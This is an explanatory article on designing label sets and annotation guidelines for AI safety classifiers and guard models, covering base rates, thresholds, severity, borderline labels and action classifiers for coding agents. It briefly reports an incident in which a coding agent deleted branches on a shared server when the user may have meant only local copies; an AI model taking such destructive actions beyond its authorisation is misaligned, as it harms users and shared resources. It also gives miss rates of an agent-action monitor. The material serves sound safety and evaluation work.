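# Designing label sets for AI safety classifiers of content and actions

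## What safety classifiers learn from labels

A safety classifier is a program that labels the content passing through an AI system, or the actions an AI agent is about to take, as harmful or harmless. Companies put them between users and chatbots, behind image generators, and between coding agents and the machines they work on. Many are guard models, which are language models trained or prompted to classify another model's inputs, outputs or actions.

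A safety classifier learns from labels, which are verdicts on items. An item can be a message, a response, a whole conversation, a single action or a sequence of actions. Developers train a model on thousands of labelled items until its output mostly matches the labels, then test it on labelled items they held back from training. The label set is the full list of labels an item can receive, with their definitions and the relations between them. A harm category is a label for something the classifier should flag, such as "self-harm".

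### From a label set to a decision

Suppose someone writes to a chatbot, "My friend has started cutting herself. What should I say to her?" Whether a classifier flags this message depends first on how the label set words its self-harm category. The documentation for OpenAI's Moderation API, a free service that scores text and images for harm, defines self-harm as content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" such acts. The message mentions cutting, and a reader could fairly call that depicting. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Meta's guard model of that name, defines the category as statements that "encourage, condone, or enable people to harm themselves", which excludes this message.

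Annotation guidelines, the written instructions that people or models follow when assigning labels, can settle such a case by stating that a request for help on another person's behalf does not count. If the guidelines don't cover the case, annotators have to guess. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI built its moderation classifier. It reports that imprecise instructions make annotators rely on their own judgement, which produces inconsistent labels that are harder for the model to learn from. To address this, staff met regularly to review borderline items and disagreements, then rewrote the instructions with more examples.

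The annotator may be a person or a language model. Members of Meta's in-house red team, who usually try to provoke bad behaviour from models, labelled the Llama Guard data. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, argue that models should do the labelling and people should decide what each category means. They gave the same long definition of nonviolent crime to three people and three language models. The people disagreed on 301 of every 1,000 conversations, while the models disagreed on 84. Annotators who all agree can still be wrong, but the gap is large, and a model rereads the whole definition for every item, which no person does. The label that developers finally treat as correct is called the reference label, whether a person or a model assigned it.

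As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, a traditional classifier is never given the policy itself. During training, it has to infer the policy from what the items labelled unsafe have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. If annotators marked most messages about a friend's self-harm as harmful, the classifier will flag messages from worried friends, whatever the guideline writers intended. It can also learn unintended patterns. Markov and colleagues report that an early version of OpenAI's classifier rated the bare phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence.

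For each new item, the trained classifier produces a score for each harm category, usually between 0 and 1. This score is often not a probability of harm, although it looks like one. One example is Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that has scored comments for toxicity since 2017. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set that was half toxic and half non-toxic, unlike any real comment section.

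Someone must then choose a threshold, the score at which the classifier flags a message. If the worried friend's message scores 0.62, a threshold of 0.5 flags it and a threshold of 0.7 lets it through. The developer must still decide what to do with a flagged message, and might block it, send it to a human reviewer or add a helpline number to the reply. Thresholds also become outdated when the model changes. OpenAI warns that developers may need to recalibrate policies that rely on its scores as it upgrades the model. Hartmann and colleagues cite a case in which rescoring a standard set of prompts with a later version of Perspective cut the number counted as toxic by 49%. Jigsaw had retrained the model without a changelog.

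The last step is the audit, in which a more expert reader relabels a sample of items and compares the new labels with the originals. OpenAI had internal auditors check the work of external annotators and treated the auditors' labels as correct. A classifier can tolerate some bad labels among the thousands it trains on, but audit labels are used to judge the other labels, so they have to come from someone who knows what the category is for.

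Many projects test a classifier on labels from the same source as its training labels. Inan and colleagues randomly split one pool of red-team labels, using three parts for training and one for testing. This measures how well the model reproduces the red team's judgements. It cannot expose a mistake that the red team made consistently, because the test labels contain the same mistake and the classifier is marked correct for repeating it. Hartmann and colleagues raise this problem with toxicity benchmarks whose labels derive from the annotation scheme used for Perspective's own training data.

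### Counting the errors

Take 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful according to their reference labels, and a classifier that flags 278.

| Reference label | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

The 198 harmless messages that the classifier flagged are false positives, and the 20 harmful ones it let through are false negatives. Recall is the share of harmful messages that it flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 80 of 278, or about 29%, so most flags are wrong even though the false-positive rate is low.

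The cause is the base rate, the share of harmful items in the traffic the classifier really sees, which is 1% in the table. With base rate b, recall r and false-positive rate f,

precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f).

A buyer can learn almost nothing from a classifier's precision without knowing the base rate, which is the share of the data that is harmful. A classifier might have a precision near 98% on a test set that is half harmful. But Markov and colleagues found self-harm in only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled. At that base rate, with the same recall and false-positive rate, the classifier's precision would be about 1.6%, or one correct flag in every 63.

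Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is even worse. It is 97.8% in the table, but a program that flagged nothing would score 99%. For this reason, Google's introductory machine-learning course advises against using accuracy on imbalanced data.

Lowering a classifier's threshold increases recall but also false positives, and raising it does the reverse. Developers can reduce this tradeoff by running two classifiers in sequence, as Anthropic does in the check it built for its coding agent, Claude Code. A fast filter errs towards blocking, and a slower step that reasons in writing reviews only the actions the filter blocked. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second step cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% and raised misses to 17%, though the miss rates are based on only 52 real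 dangerous actions.

Each of these numbers depends on the reference labels being correct. If the worried friend's message is mislabeled "harmful", a classifier that lets it through is scored as making a false negative, and a developer who retrains it to remove that "error" makes the product worse.

### Content and actions

The Claude Code check is an action classifier, which judges what an agent is about to do. A content classifier judges what a text or image contains. The text or image often gives an annotator most of what they need to label it, but an action alone may not be enough. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" of a code repository, and the agent started deleting branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The same command would have been fine if the user had asked for the shared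 branches by name.

The label applies to the action and the user's authorisation taken together. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but the developers remove the agent's commentary so that it cannot sway the result. Even so, in most of the misses they examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it.

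### From toxicity scores to written policies

The first widely used safety label for online text was a single toxicity score, from Jigsaw's Perspective. Jigsaw's published definition of a toxic comment was one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to drive people out of a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues point out that annotators were told to apply the label if either condition was met, so the model learned a broader category than the one its users read about. In their survey of 241 papers that use or study Perspective, they found researchers using the toxicity score to measure hate speech, political incivility or the safety of language models. In one test on incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress, Perspective's best F1 (an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low) was 0.33. The wording of a label therefore also affects how people use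 a classifier, because they read the name and assume they know what it covers.

The next label sets were lists of harms. OpenAI's 2022 categories covered sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, with graded subcategories. Llama Guard, released in December 2023, had six harm categories. The list was part of the model's prompt, so developers could replace it without retraining the model.

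gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025, takes that idea to its end. The developer supplies a written policy and an item, and the model reasons in text about how the one applies to the other before it gives a verdict. Changing the policy means editing a document. The price is speed, and sometimes quality. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) puts the larger model at 46.3% on a strict internal test, which counts an item as correct only if the verdict is right under every one of several policies at once. The much larger gpt-5-thinking reached 43.2%. The company adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better.

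Safety classifiers often don't follow the written policy in their prompt. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) took items that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, which made "safe" the right answer. DynaGuard, a guard model built to follow custom policies, switched to "safe" in only 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, switched in 64%, and in 82% when it reasoned first. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) reports a similar weakness in image classifiers, which often recognise risky content without reliably following a changed policy.

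Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) built a harder test in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*. Each set pairs both of two rules with both of two scenarios. Each scenario breaks one rule and complies with the other, so the verdict can't be determined from the rule or the scenario alone. Random guessing gets all four verdicts right in 6.25% of sets, and the guard models they tested did so in 1% or less. A general language model got no sets fully right when it had to answer in one word, but got 74.4% right on a sample of 40 sets when it could reason step by step.

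These failures occur mostly in models that answer immediately, and that audit did not test gpt-oss-safeguard. Berlin and Swanda found that the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model applied their long definitions about as consistently as the leading general models in most categories. Long, complex policies still hurt performance. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for guards that take a written policy, found that both gpt-oss-safeguard models did far better when the test identified the relevant part of the policy for them. Anyone who buys a policy-reading classifier can easily run the basic check by deleting a rule and seeing whether the verdicts change.

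All of these designs are in use in 2026, but the oldest, Perspective, will stay active only until December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. OpenAI's Moderation API scores content against 13 fixed harm categories. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes training data that mix real traffic, expert annotation and synthetic examples. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers first and passes the content they flag to a reasoning model that applies a written policy.

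Anthropic produces the labels from a written document. In August 2026 it announced that it had rewritten the rules behind the biology classifier for its Claude Fable 5 model, adding detailed exemptions for harmless uses. It then generated new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, the system diverted about 85% fewer biology questions to a weaker model. Much of that reduction came from describing harmless material more carefully.

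Action classifiers are now common. The Claude Code check has been the default on most individual and team plans since August 14, 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers reviewed approval requests that included one dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been careless because they were not working on their own code, but users of the real product approve 97% of requests.

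### The class without a definition

Every label set described so far defines its harms, in a sentence or in several hundred lines, but defines what is safe in far less detail. In the Moderation API, the overall verdict field is true if the model classifies the content as potentially harmful, and "false otherwise". Inan and colleagues wrote a paragraph for each of Llama Guard's six harm categories, and their guidelines note what is acceptable within each one. They wrote no paragraph for "Safe", the largest class in their data, with 7,228 of 13,997 prompts.

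"Safe" in such a system means only that nothing on the list applied, so a request for help building an illegal gun is "safe" if no category covers it. Llama Guard's developers trained it to follow this rule. For some examples, they deleted from the prompt every category that the item violated and changed its label to "safe". *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) describes a similar use of Shieldstral, a newer policy-reading model. The researchers asked it ten questions about each social media post, one for each harm label, and recorded the post as safe if all ten scores fell below 0.5.

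A catch-all class, such as "not harmful", is defined only as whatever no other label covers. It includes recipes, small talk, messages from people worried about a friend, and any harm that nobody thought to list. A named harmless category, such as "sex education" or "seeking help for someone else", has its own definition. The central question in designing a label set is whether a catch-all class can have a useful definition, or whether named harmless categories should replace or supplement it.

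## Choosing what to label and how the labels relate

The contents of a catch-all class depend on how the designer defined the other labels. Those definitions depend on how people will use the labels.

### What the label is for

Different teams could all ask for a "harm" label but need different labels, because they will use them differently. A chatbot company may want to block a reply before the user sees it, which requires a fast verdict on text that may be incomplete. A security team may want a log of employees who keep asking for phishing emails, even if the chatbot always refuses. A moderator wants a queue of doubtful items to review. A safety team wants to report how often a model misbehaved last quarter. It can wait for the whole conversation before labeling, but it can't compare quarters if the categories change between them.

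Designers of a label set have to decide what counts as "harm", because the word alone doesn't settle it. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) sets out a framework that treats a concept like toxicity as a construct, meaning something nobody can observe directly. A researcher has to choose observable features to stand for it, a step called operationalisation. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) applies the framework to an employer who operationalises "employee quality" as past salary averaged over three years. The average is exact, but using it underrates anyone whose last employer underpaid them.

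Wallach, Desai and Pangakis (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, divide measurement into four levels. The background concept is everything people might mean by "harm". The systematised concept is the particular meaning someone has chosen and written down. The measurement instrument is whatever applies that meaning, such as a questionnaire or a classifier, and the measurements are the results for individual items. They argue that machine-learning researchers tend to jump from the background concept straight to the instrument. In a labelling project, that means asking people to tick "hate" on a form without first defining it. A later version of the argument, *Position* (2025), adds that these concepts are often contested. If so, someone has to choose a meaning for "hate", because better annotators won't discover a true one.

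*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety benchmark for chatbots from the industry consortium MLCommons. Its designers distinguish a hazard, which is a potential source of harm, from the harm itself, and both from risk, which combines an event's likelihood and severity. They chose categories that cover hazardous content in responses, and they state that they did not develop these categories to assess the risk of actual harm. This limit is sensible because an annotator can see whether a reply encourages someone to cut themselves but can't know whether anyone did.

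A designer can test the chosen meaning before anyone starts labelling. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) lists the components of validity that Jacobs and Wallach describe, and several apply directly to labels. Content validity requires the operationalisation to cover every relevant part of the construct, so a hate label that covers only slurs lacks it. Discriminant validity requires that the measurements don't pick up some other construct. OpenAI's early classifier lacked this when it scored the phrase "black women." as hateful, because it was partly detecting mentions of a group. Predictive validity requires the measurements to predict what they should. If a harassment label works, the accounts it flags most should also be the ones that other users complain about.

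Some categories matter only in certain products. AILuminate groups sexual content and specialised advice as "contextual hazards", and whoever runs the benchmark can leave them out. An erotic story is a failure for a children's homework helper but the intended output of some other products. Annotators shouldn't have to guess which product they are labelling for. They can label the sexual content, and each product's developers can decide how to handle it.

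### Message, response or conversation

What to label depends largely on the decision the label will inform. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the documentation for the 2025 version of its guard model, describes filtering either user prompts, which catches problems before the chatbot answers, or responses, which gives the chatbot a chance to handle a harmful prompt safely. In some of Meta's internal tests, filtering prompts reduced safety violations more than filtering responses did, but it also caused more refusals. One would expect this, because a label on a prompt is partly a prediction of how the chatbot will respond.

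The item to be labeled is often only part of the text an annotator has to read. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, Llama Guard 4 receives a conversation but assesses only the last message. The developer must leave out the reply when checking a user's message, and must include the user's message as context when checking a reply. Ghosh and colleagues similarly tell human annotators to judge the response and use the prompt only for context and signs of intent. Without such a rule, an annotator who reads a vile question followed by a polite refusal may well mark the refusal as harmful.

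*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) instead labels a question and its answer as one unit. The dataset has about 265,000 such pairs, built from 44,600 prompts, so the same question can appear in both a safe pair and an unsafe one. These labels suit research on how chatbots answer, but they are a poor basis for a filter that receives only prompts, because the label often depends on the answer.

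Labelling single exchanges can also miss hazards that emerge over a longer dialogue, a limitation that Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge in AILuminate, which tests one prompt and one response at a time. Berlin and Swanda label the whole conversation because an attacker can build towards something harmful in small steps, and a reply that looks innocent alone may complete the plan. But a conversation label comes too late to block anything. It also doesn't identify the message at fault, so if one reply in a forty-message conversation is harmful, the classifier has to infer which one.

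The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard model from Alibaba's Qwen team. One variant judges a response token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) while the chatbot is still writing it, so the system can stop a reply midway. The team says this variant performs modestly worse than judging the finished text.

When an item has several parts, labelling each part keeps information that a joint label would discard. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 1.5 million items with separate labels for images, requests about them and chatbots' responses. For example, a photograph of a front door is harmless, but a request to explain how to break in through it may not be, and the response might be a refusal.

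### Intent and content

A single "harassment" label can mean that a user tried to harass someone or that abusive material appeared in the conversation. Berlin and Swanda use a separate yes-or-no label for each. The intent label marks an attempt to cause or obtain harm, and the content label marks harmful material anywhere in the conversation.

| | Harmful content appears | No harmful content appears |
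|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent | A user asks for a message defaming a coworker, and the chatbot writes it | A user asks for the same message, and the chatbot refuses |
| No harmful intent | A user asks for a summary of a forum thread, and the summary repeats abuse from it | A user asks how a company should handle harassment complaints |

Each combination calls for a different response. Intent without content means that someone probed the system and it did not produce harmful material. Content without intent suggests that harmful material entered the conversation during an innocent request, perhaps through a retrieved document. If both are present and the chatbot produced the material, a safeguard failed. Clean conversations have neither, and they include harmless discussion of harassment, so the HR question above falls in the same class as a question about recipes.

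The same two labels can then serve customers with different needs. Berlin and Swanda describe a consumer chatbot that ignores intent, since asking isn't a violation, and only blocks harmful content. An internal chatbot might log intent even when the model refused, so that the company's security team can look into repeat offenders. If the two labels were merged, neither customer could separate intent from harmful content later.

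Intent is the harder of the two to label. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), which describes AILuminate's predecessor, concedes that annotators cannot always infer a user's true intent from a prompt. When Berlin and Swanda checked a sample of conversations on which leading models still disagreed, they found that the verdict often depended on how suspicious the reader already was of the user. A designer can reduce the problem by defining intent as what the user asked for in writing, which an annotator can point to. This definition will miss some malicious users who ask politely, but annotators couldn't have identified them reliably anyway.

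The content label is also incomplete, because it doesn't record who supplied the material. If a victim pastes in threatening messages from an ex-partner and asks how to report them, the conversation contains harmful content but no harmful intent. The same is true when a chatbot produces abuse unprompted. A developer who counts chatbot failures needs to tell these cases apart, either with a third label for the source or, as in SafeAtlas-VL, with separate labels for the request and the response.

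### Severity

Labels can also grade how severe the harm would be, which intent and content labels leave out. Ji and colleagues grade every unsafe pair as minor, moderate or severe, according to its impact and the response it would require. People can handle minor harm themselves, moderate harm needs a government or professional agency, and severe harm needs national or international resources. Their examples for privacy violations are accidentally revealing a friend's contact details (minor), leaking health records (moderate) and a breach exposing millions of people (severe).

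This scale measures how many people are affected more than how badly any one of them is hurt. A severe harm must target a group, and the definition of moderate harm includes the death of an individual. A conversation in which someone plans their own suicide could therefore never rank above moderate. That ranking might suit a national regulator, but it would be dangerous in a system that decides which conversations a crisis counsellor reads first. The scale also fits some categories badly. Ji and colleagues list no severe form of copyright infringement and no minor form of human trafficking.

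Grading the severity of harm is harder for a classifier than separating safe content from unsafe. The classifier that Ji and colleagues trained on their data reached an F1 of 0.93 at separating safe pairs from unsafe ones, but only 0.49 on minor harm, 0.81 on moderate and 0.67 on severe. About 72% of the unsafe pairs were moderate, so it had far fewer examples of the other two grades. It caught 94% of unsafe pairs overall, so most of the grading errors were probably unsafe pairs given the wrong grade, not unsafe pairs labeled safe.

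Severity is still worth recording, because it tells a developer where to put the threshold. If missing a harmful item costs m and wrongly flagging a harmless one costs f, then flagging pays off whenever the probability of harm exceeds

f / (f + m).

If missing a harmful item is as bad as flagging a harmless one, the threshold for flagging is 0.5. If a miss is 19 times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.05. A developer whose only label is "harmful" has to use the same threshold for rude jokes and nerve gas. These thresholds assume that the classifier's score is a true probability, so the developer first has to check the scores against real outcomes.

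### One label or several

Labels are exclusive if no item can receive two of them, and exhaustive if every item receives at least one. A forced choice, in which the annotator picks exactly one label, requires both.

Vidgen and colleagues tried to make the categories in version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark mutually exclusive, and had to write rules for cases that overlapped. Violence against oneself counted as self-harm, not as violent crime. A sexual crime counted as sex-related even if it was violent, or as child sexual exploitation if the victim was under 18. Vidgen and colleagues were already considering a tagging system in which an item could belong to several categories. For version 1.0, Ghosh and colleagues told annotators that a response might be unacceptable under several categories, and that they only had to decide whether it was unacceptable under any of them.

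The MLCommons benchmark assigns each test prompt to a single hazard, with 1,000 prompts per hazard in each of its two prompt sets. Even when harmful material could fit more than one category, exclusive labels let a designer balance a test set, report percentages that add up to 100, or send each case to a single team.

A forced choice also distorts the scores. A model trained to pick one label usually gives each label i a raw score zᵢ, then converts it into a share of the total:

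pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Suppose a classifier gives a racist threat raw scores of 3 for hate, 3 for harassment and 0 for "safe". Softmax converts these into probabilities that sum to 1, which are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. With a threshold of 0.5 on each category, the classifier flags nothing, even though it gives "safe" a very low probability. Scoring each category independently with 1 / (1 + exp(−zᵢ)), where zᵢ is the category's raw score, gives 0.95 for both hate and harassment. A developer who has to use softmax can add up the probabilities of the harm categories before applying the threshold, which here gives 0.98.

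*PL-Guard* (Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues, 2025), a Polish safety benchmark, uses a single label per item. Annotators picked the hazard that fitted best. When the team added training data with several labels per item, they kept only the top-ranked label, and they scored only the first category that competing models listed. One of those models, PolyGuard-Qwen, scored 0.92 on separating safe from unsafe text but 0.36 on naming the category. Some drop was inevitable because choosing among 14 categories is harder than choosing between two answers, but a model that correctly lists two hazards can also lose the point if it doesn't put the labelled one first. Krasnodębska and colleagues argue that the safe-or-unsafe verdict matters most in deployment, which is true for a blocking filter.

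Annotators who can choose several labels may still choose only one. Berlin and Swanda found that people often filed a conversation under one neighbouring category and added no others. A form with a separate question for each category would make that harder, but annotators would have more questions to answer.

When each harm category has its own yes-or-no question, the categories don't have to be exhaustive, because an item can get "no" to every question. Items that do are in effect a catch-all class, even if the label set doesn't name one.

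### How many categories

| Label set | What gets the label | Harm categories | Verdict | Where insults about a coworker's work belong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | A chatbot's response | 12, in three groups | Acceptable or not, with no category required | Nonviolent crimes, if they amount to psychological abuse |
| Llama Guard 4 | The last message | 14 | Safe or unsafe, with a list of categories | No clear category |
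| PKU-SafeRLHF | A question and its answer | 19 | Safe or unsafe, with categories and three severity levels | Insulting behaviour |
| Qwen3Guard | A prompt or a response | 9, one of them for prompts only | Safe, controversial or unsafe, with a category | Unethical acts |

The last column shows that the number of categories is a poor guide to what a label set covers. Qwen3Guard has the shortest list, but its "unethical acts" category includes insults, defamation, extremism and discrimination. Llama Guard 4 has more categories but none for ordinary harassment. It covers threats and intimidation under nonviolent crimes, sexual harassment under sex-related crimes, and attacks on personal characteristics such as race or religion under hate. An anonymous campaign to convince someone that they are bad at their job could fit none of these categories.

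Categories with the same name can also differ. Meta aligned Llama Guard 4 with the MLCommons hazards and added a category for the abuse of code-running tools. Llama Guard 4 has a separate category for elections, as did version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark, while AILuminate puts election advice under "specialized advice". Llama Guard 4 also has a "specialized advice" category. AILuminate accepts medical advice with a disclaimer, such as a suggestion to see a doctor, but Llama Guard 4's definition covers any response that contains medical advice, even with a disclaimer, so a chatbot that always adds one could pass under AILuminate and fail under Llama Guard 4.

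Adding categories makes a label set more informative until people can no longer tell the categories apart. Ji and colleagues report a trade-off between making their categories finer and keeping them separate. The correlation between "economic crime" and "white-collar crime" was 0.55, so annotators often applied both or neither. This is because the two definitions cover similar crimes: fraud and money laundering in the first, and embezzlement and insider trading in the second. Privacy violations and cybercrime overlapped less, at 0.36. Some overlap is harmless when an item can have several labels, since stealing someone's medical records is both a privacy violation and a cybercrime.

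A category is worth splitting when someone will treat the two halves differently. If the same team handles fraud and embezzlement in the same way, separate labels add work for annotators without any benefit. AILuminate and Llama Guard 4 both put suicide and disordered eating in one category, but a chatbot that offers a different helpline for each would need to separate them. A designer also needs enough examples of each category to test it. Krasnodębska and colleagues labelled more than 7,000 texts but set aside only 50 test items per hazard, so two extra mistakes would change a category's recall by four percentage points.

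A hierarchy avoids some of these choices. NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* has a list of 23 categories, while SafeAtlas-VL has 15 divided into 55 subcategories. Annotators can label at the finer level, and a developer can combine the results when a subcategory is too rare to analyse. This works only if each subcategory has one parent. Vidgen and colleagues placed human trafficking under nonviolent crimes and sex trafficking under sex-related crimes, so someone who wants to count all trafficking has to check both categories.

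### Cases in between

Annotators will hesitate to call some items safe or unsafe, possibly for different reasons, which a single "borderline" label would mix together. The question "How many of these sleeping pills would be dangerous?" gives them three reasons to hesitate. Reasonable companies disagree about whether a chatbot should answer it. The harm is grave if the worst reading is correct. And an annotator who sees only that message can't know whether the user is a worried parent or someone in crisis, although the previous message might make it obvious.

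| Label | What it records | Use in training | Effect on thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline class | Reasonable policies disagree about this item | Keep as a class of its own | Each product counts the class as safe or as unsafe |
| Severity level | How bad the harm would be | Train on the order of the levels | Lower the threshold as severity rises |
| "Cannot tell" | The annotator lacks information | Find the missing context, then relabel | None until someone relabels it; at run time, send to a reviewer |

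Qwen3Guard is the best-known guard model with a borderline class. Its "controversial" label is for content whose harmfulness depends on context or the application. Developers can count controversial items as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The mode makes a large difference to test results because public test sets have different thresholds for unsafe content. The largest model's F1 on ToxicChat was 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode, while on Aegis it was 91.4 and 76.0, respectively.

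The Qwen team reports an average F1 of 90.0 across seven English prompt benchmarks, using whichever mode did better on each. With a single mode for all seven, the average is 86.2 in strict and 86.3 in loose, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard-Qwen, an older competitor. The choice of modes is therefore not a reason to expect an F1 of 90, but it is still useful to a developer, who can label a few hundred of their own items and pick the mode that matches their policy.

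The team also had few human labels for "controversial", so it used models to create them. It split the training data in half and trained two models on one half, using different proportions of safe and unsafe examples to make one model stricter than the other. Both models then labelled the second half, and any item on which they disagreed was labelled controversial. The team then swapped the halves and repeated the process. (Its report is inconsistent about which proportion produced the stricter model.) In the terms of Wallach and colleagues, the instrument no longer matches the systematised concept. "Controversial" is defined by disagreement between policies, but the procedure finds items near one model's decision boundary, and an item can be there because it is badly worded or in an unusual dialect.

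SafeAtlas-VL has a similar problem with its five levels, which run from "safe core" to "unsafe core". For requests and responses, Wang and colleagues combined the verdicts of three guard models. They put items with unanimous verdicts at the two ends of the scale and items the models disagreed on in the middle three levels. Human annotators judged the higher-level item riskier in 61.8% of pairs one level apart and in 80.2% of pairs further apart. The levels therefore partly track risk, but they aren't a severity scale. All three models may agree that a crude insult is unsafe and disagree about a subtle question on growing a pathogen, which would put the insult above the question.

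Software can blur the difference further by converting labels to numbers. Mozilla.ai's wrapper for Qwen3Guard, documented in *qwen3 guard*, converts safe, controversial and unsafe into risk scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. Readers might mistake 0.5 for an even chance of harm or for harm of medium severity. Guard models with only two classes also produce intermediate scores. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* defines the score as the probability the model gives to "unsafe" as the first token of its answer. A score of 0.5 from that model could result from a contested policy, missing context or an unfamiliar topic, and the score doesn't show which.

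An annotator who chooses "cannot tell" lacks the evidence to decide, so the next step should be to gather more. Ghosh and colleagues tell annotators to assume benign intent when an item is ambiguous, and to flag it for further review when they truly can't decide. If annotators mark every ambiguous item as harmless, the classifier learns to let such items through.

It is better to keep doubtful items and count them than to delete them. Wang and colleagues discarded images on which two labelling models disagreed about safety or category. The remaining labels are cleaner, but the classifier will still have to classify difficult images in use, and a test set filtered in the same way will overstate its performance. If annotators answer "cannot tell" for a tenth of all messages, the designer has probably chosen too small an item and should show them the rest of the conversation.

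### One conversation under three schemes

A user tells a chatbot that a Muslim colleague got the promotion they wanted. They ask it to write an anonymous email to the whole office that mocks her religion and accuses her of faking her expenses, which they admit is untrue. The chatbot declines to mock her religion but writes the accusation.

AILuminate's definitions of defamation and hate are enough to label this conversation. Defamation is a false statement likely to injure a living person's reputation, and hate is content that demeans people because of personal characteristics such as religion.

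| Scheme | Result |
|---|---|
| One forced choice | Defamation |
| Several labels | Defamation and hate |
| Intent and content | Defamation: intent yes, content yes. Hate: intent yes, content no |

The forced choice leaves the request to mock the colleague's religion unrecorded. Another annotator might reasonably choose "hate" instead, which would leave out the false accusation. The two annotators would then count as disagreeing, even though they understood the conversation the same way.

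Using several labels records both harms, but the labels don't show which one the chatbot committed and which it refused. A developer counting hateful outputs would include this conversation and might retrain the model to fix something it did right. A classifier trained to block hateful replies would learn from an example that has no hateful reply.

Separate intent and content labels show that the safeguard worked for hate and failed for defamation. They don't record that the email was meant for one office and not for a newspaper, which a severity label would capture. If the user had pasted in their own draft of the religious insults, the conversation would contain hateful content, and the chatbot's refusal would look like a failure unless another label recorded who wrote that content. With all 12 AILuminate categories, the scheme requires 24 yes-or-no answers for every conversation. A language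 model can supply these easily, but a person will soon start to skip them.

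## Writing definitions and annotation guidelines

AILuminate's definitions were enough to label the email about the colleague because the user admitted that the accusation was false. Most conversations are less clear, and many definitions are vaguer. OpenAI's Moderation API, for example, defines harassment as content that "expresses, incites, or promotes harassing language towards any target". An annotator can't tell from this definition what counts as harassing or whether the villain of a video game is a target.

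### Rules and opinions

Before writing detailed guidelines, a designer has to decide what to ask annotators for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive guidelines, which tell annotators to apply a stated rule whether or not they agree with it, from descriptive guidelines, which ask for their own judgement.

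In one experiment, 60 annotators in three randomly assigned groups labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The other two judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, one using detailed guidelines and the other using only a short definition.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
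|---|---|---|
| Give a personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply full guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement, corrected for chance, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Annotators given the short definition agreed no more than those asked for their opinions. Both groups had low agreement and tended to split over the same posts, so the annotators with the short definition were probably using their own opinions.

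A company that enforces a content policy needs prescriptive labels, because its classifier should apply the policy and not the annotators' average opinion. When prescriptive annotators disagree, either someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are unclear, and the company can fix both problems. Descriptive labels suit projects that measure the opinions themselves, such as how many users would find a reply offensive. They are expensive to collect properly. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative spread of opinion on each item takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators from the relevant population. Many dataset creators instead give a few annotators a vague instruction, and the resulting labels reflect neither a consistent rule nor a meaningful range of opinion.

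Annotators bring their own moral views even to neutrally worded tasks. For *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people to rate 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with its prompt. They used a language model to detect moral language and found none in the instructions, but found it in 24.4% of the annotators' 5,372 comments. Some annotators condemned the prompt, although they had been asked to judge the image. One took a distorted face as a sign of pain. Harm ratings were higher when comments expressed care for others, concern about equality or disgust at something impure.

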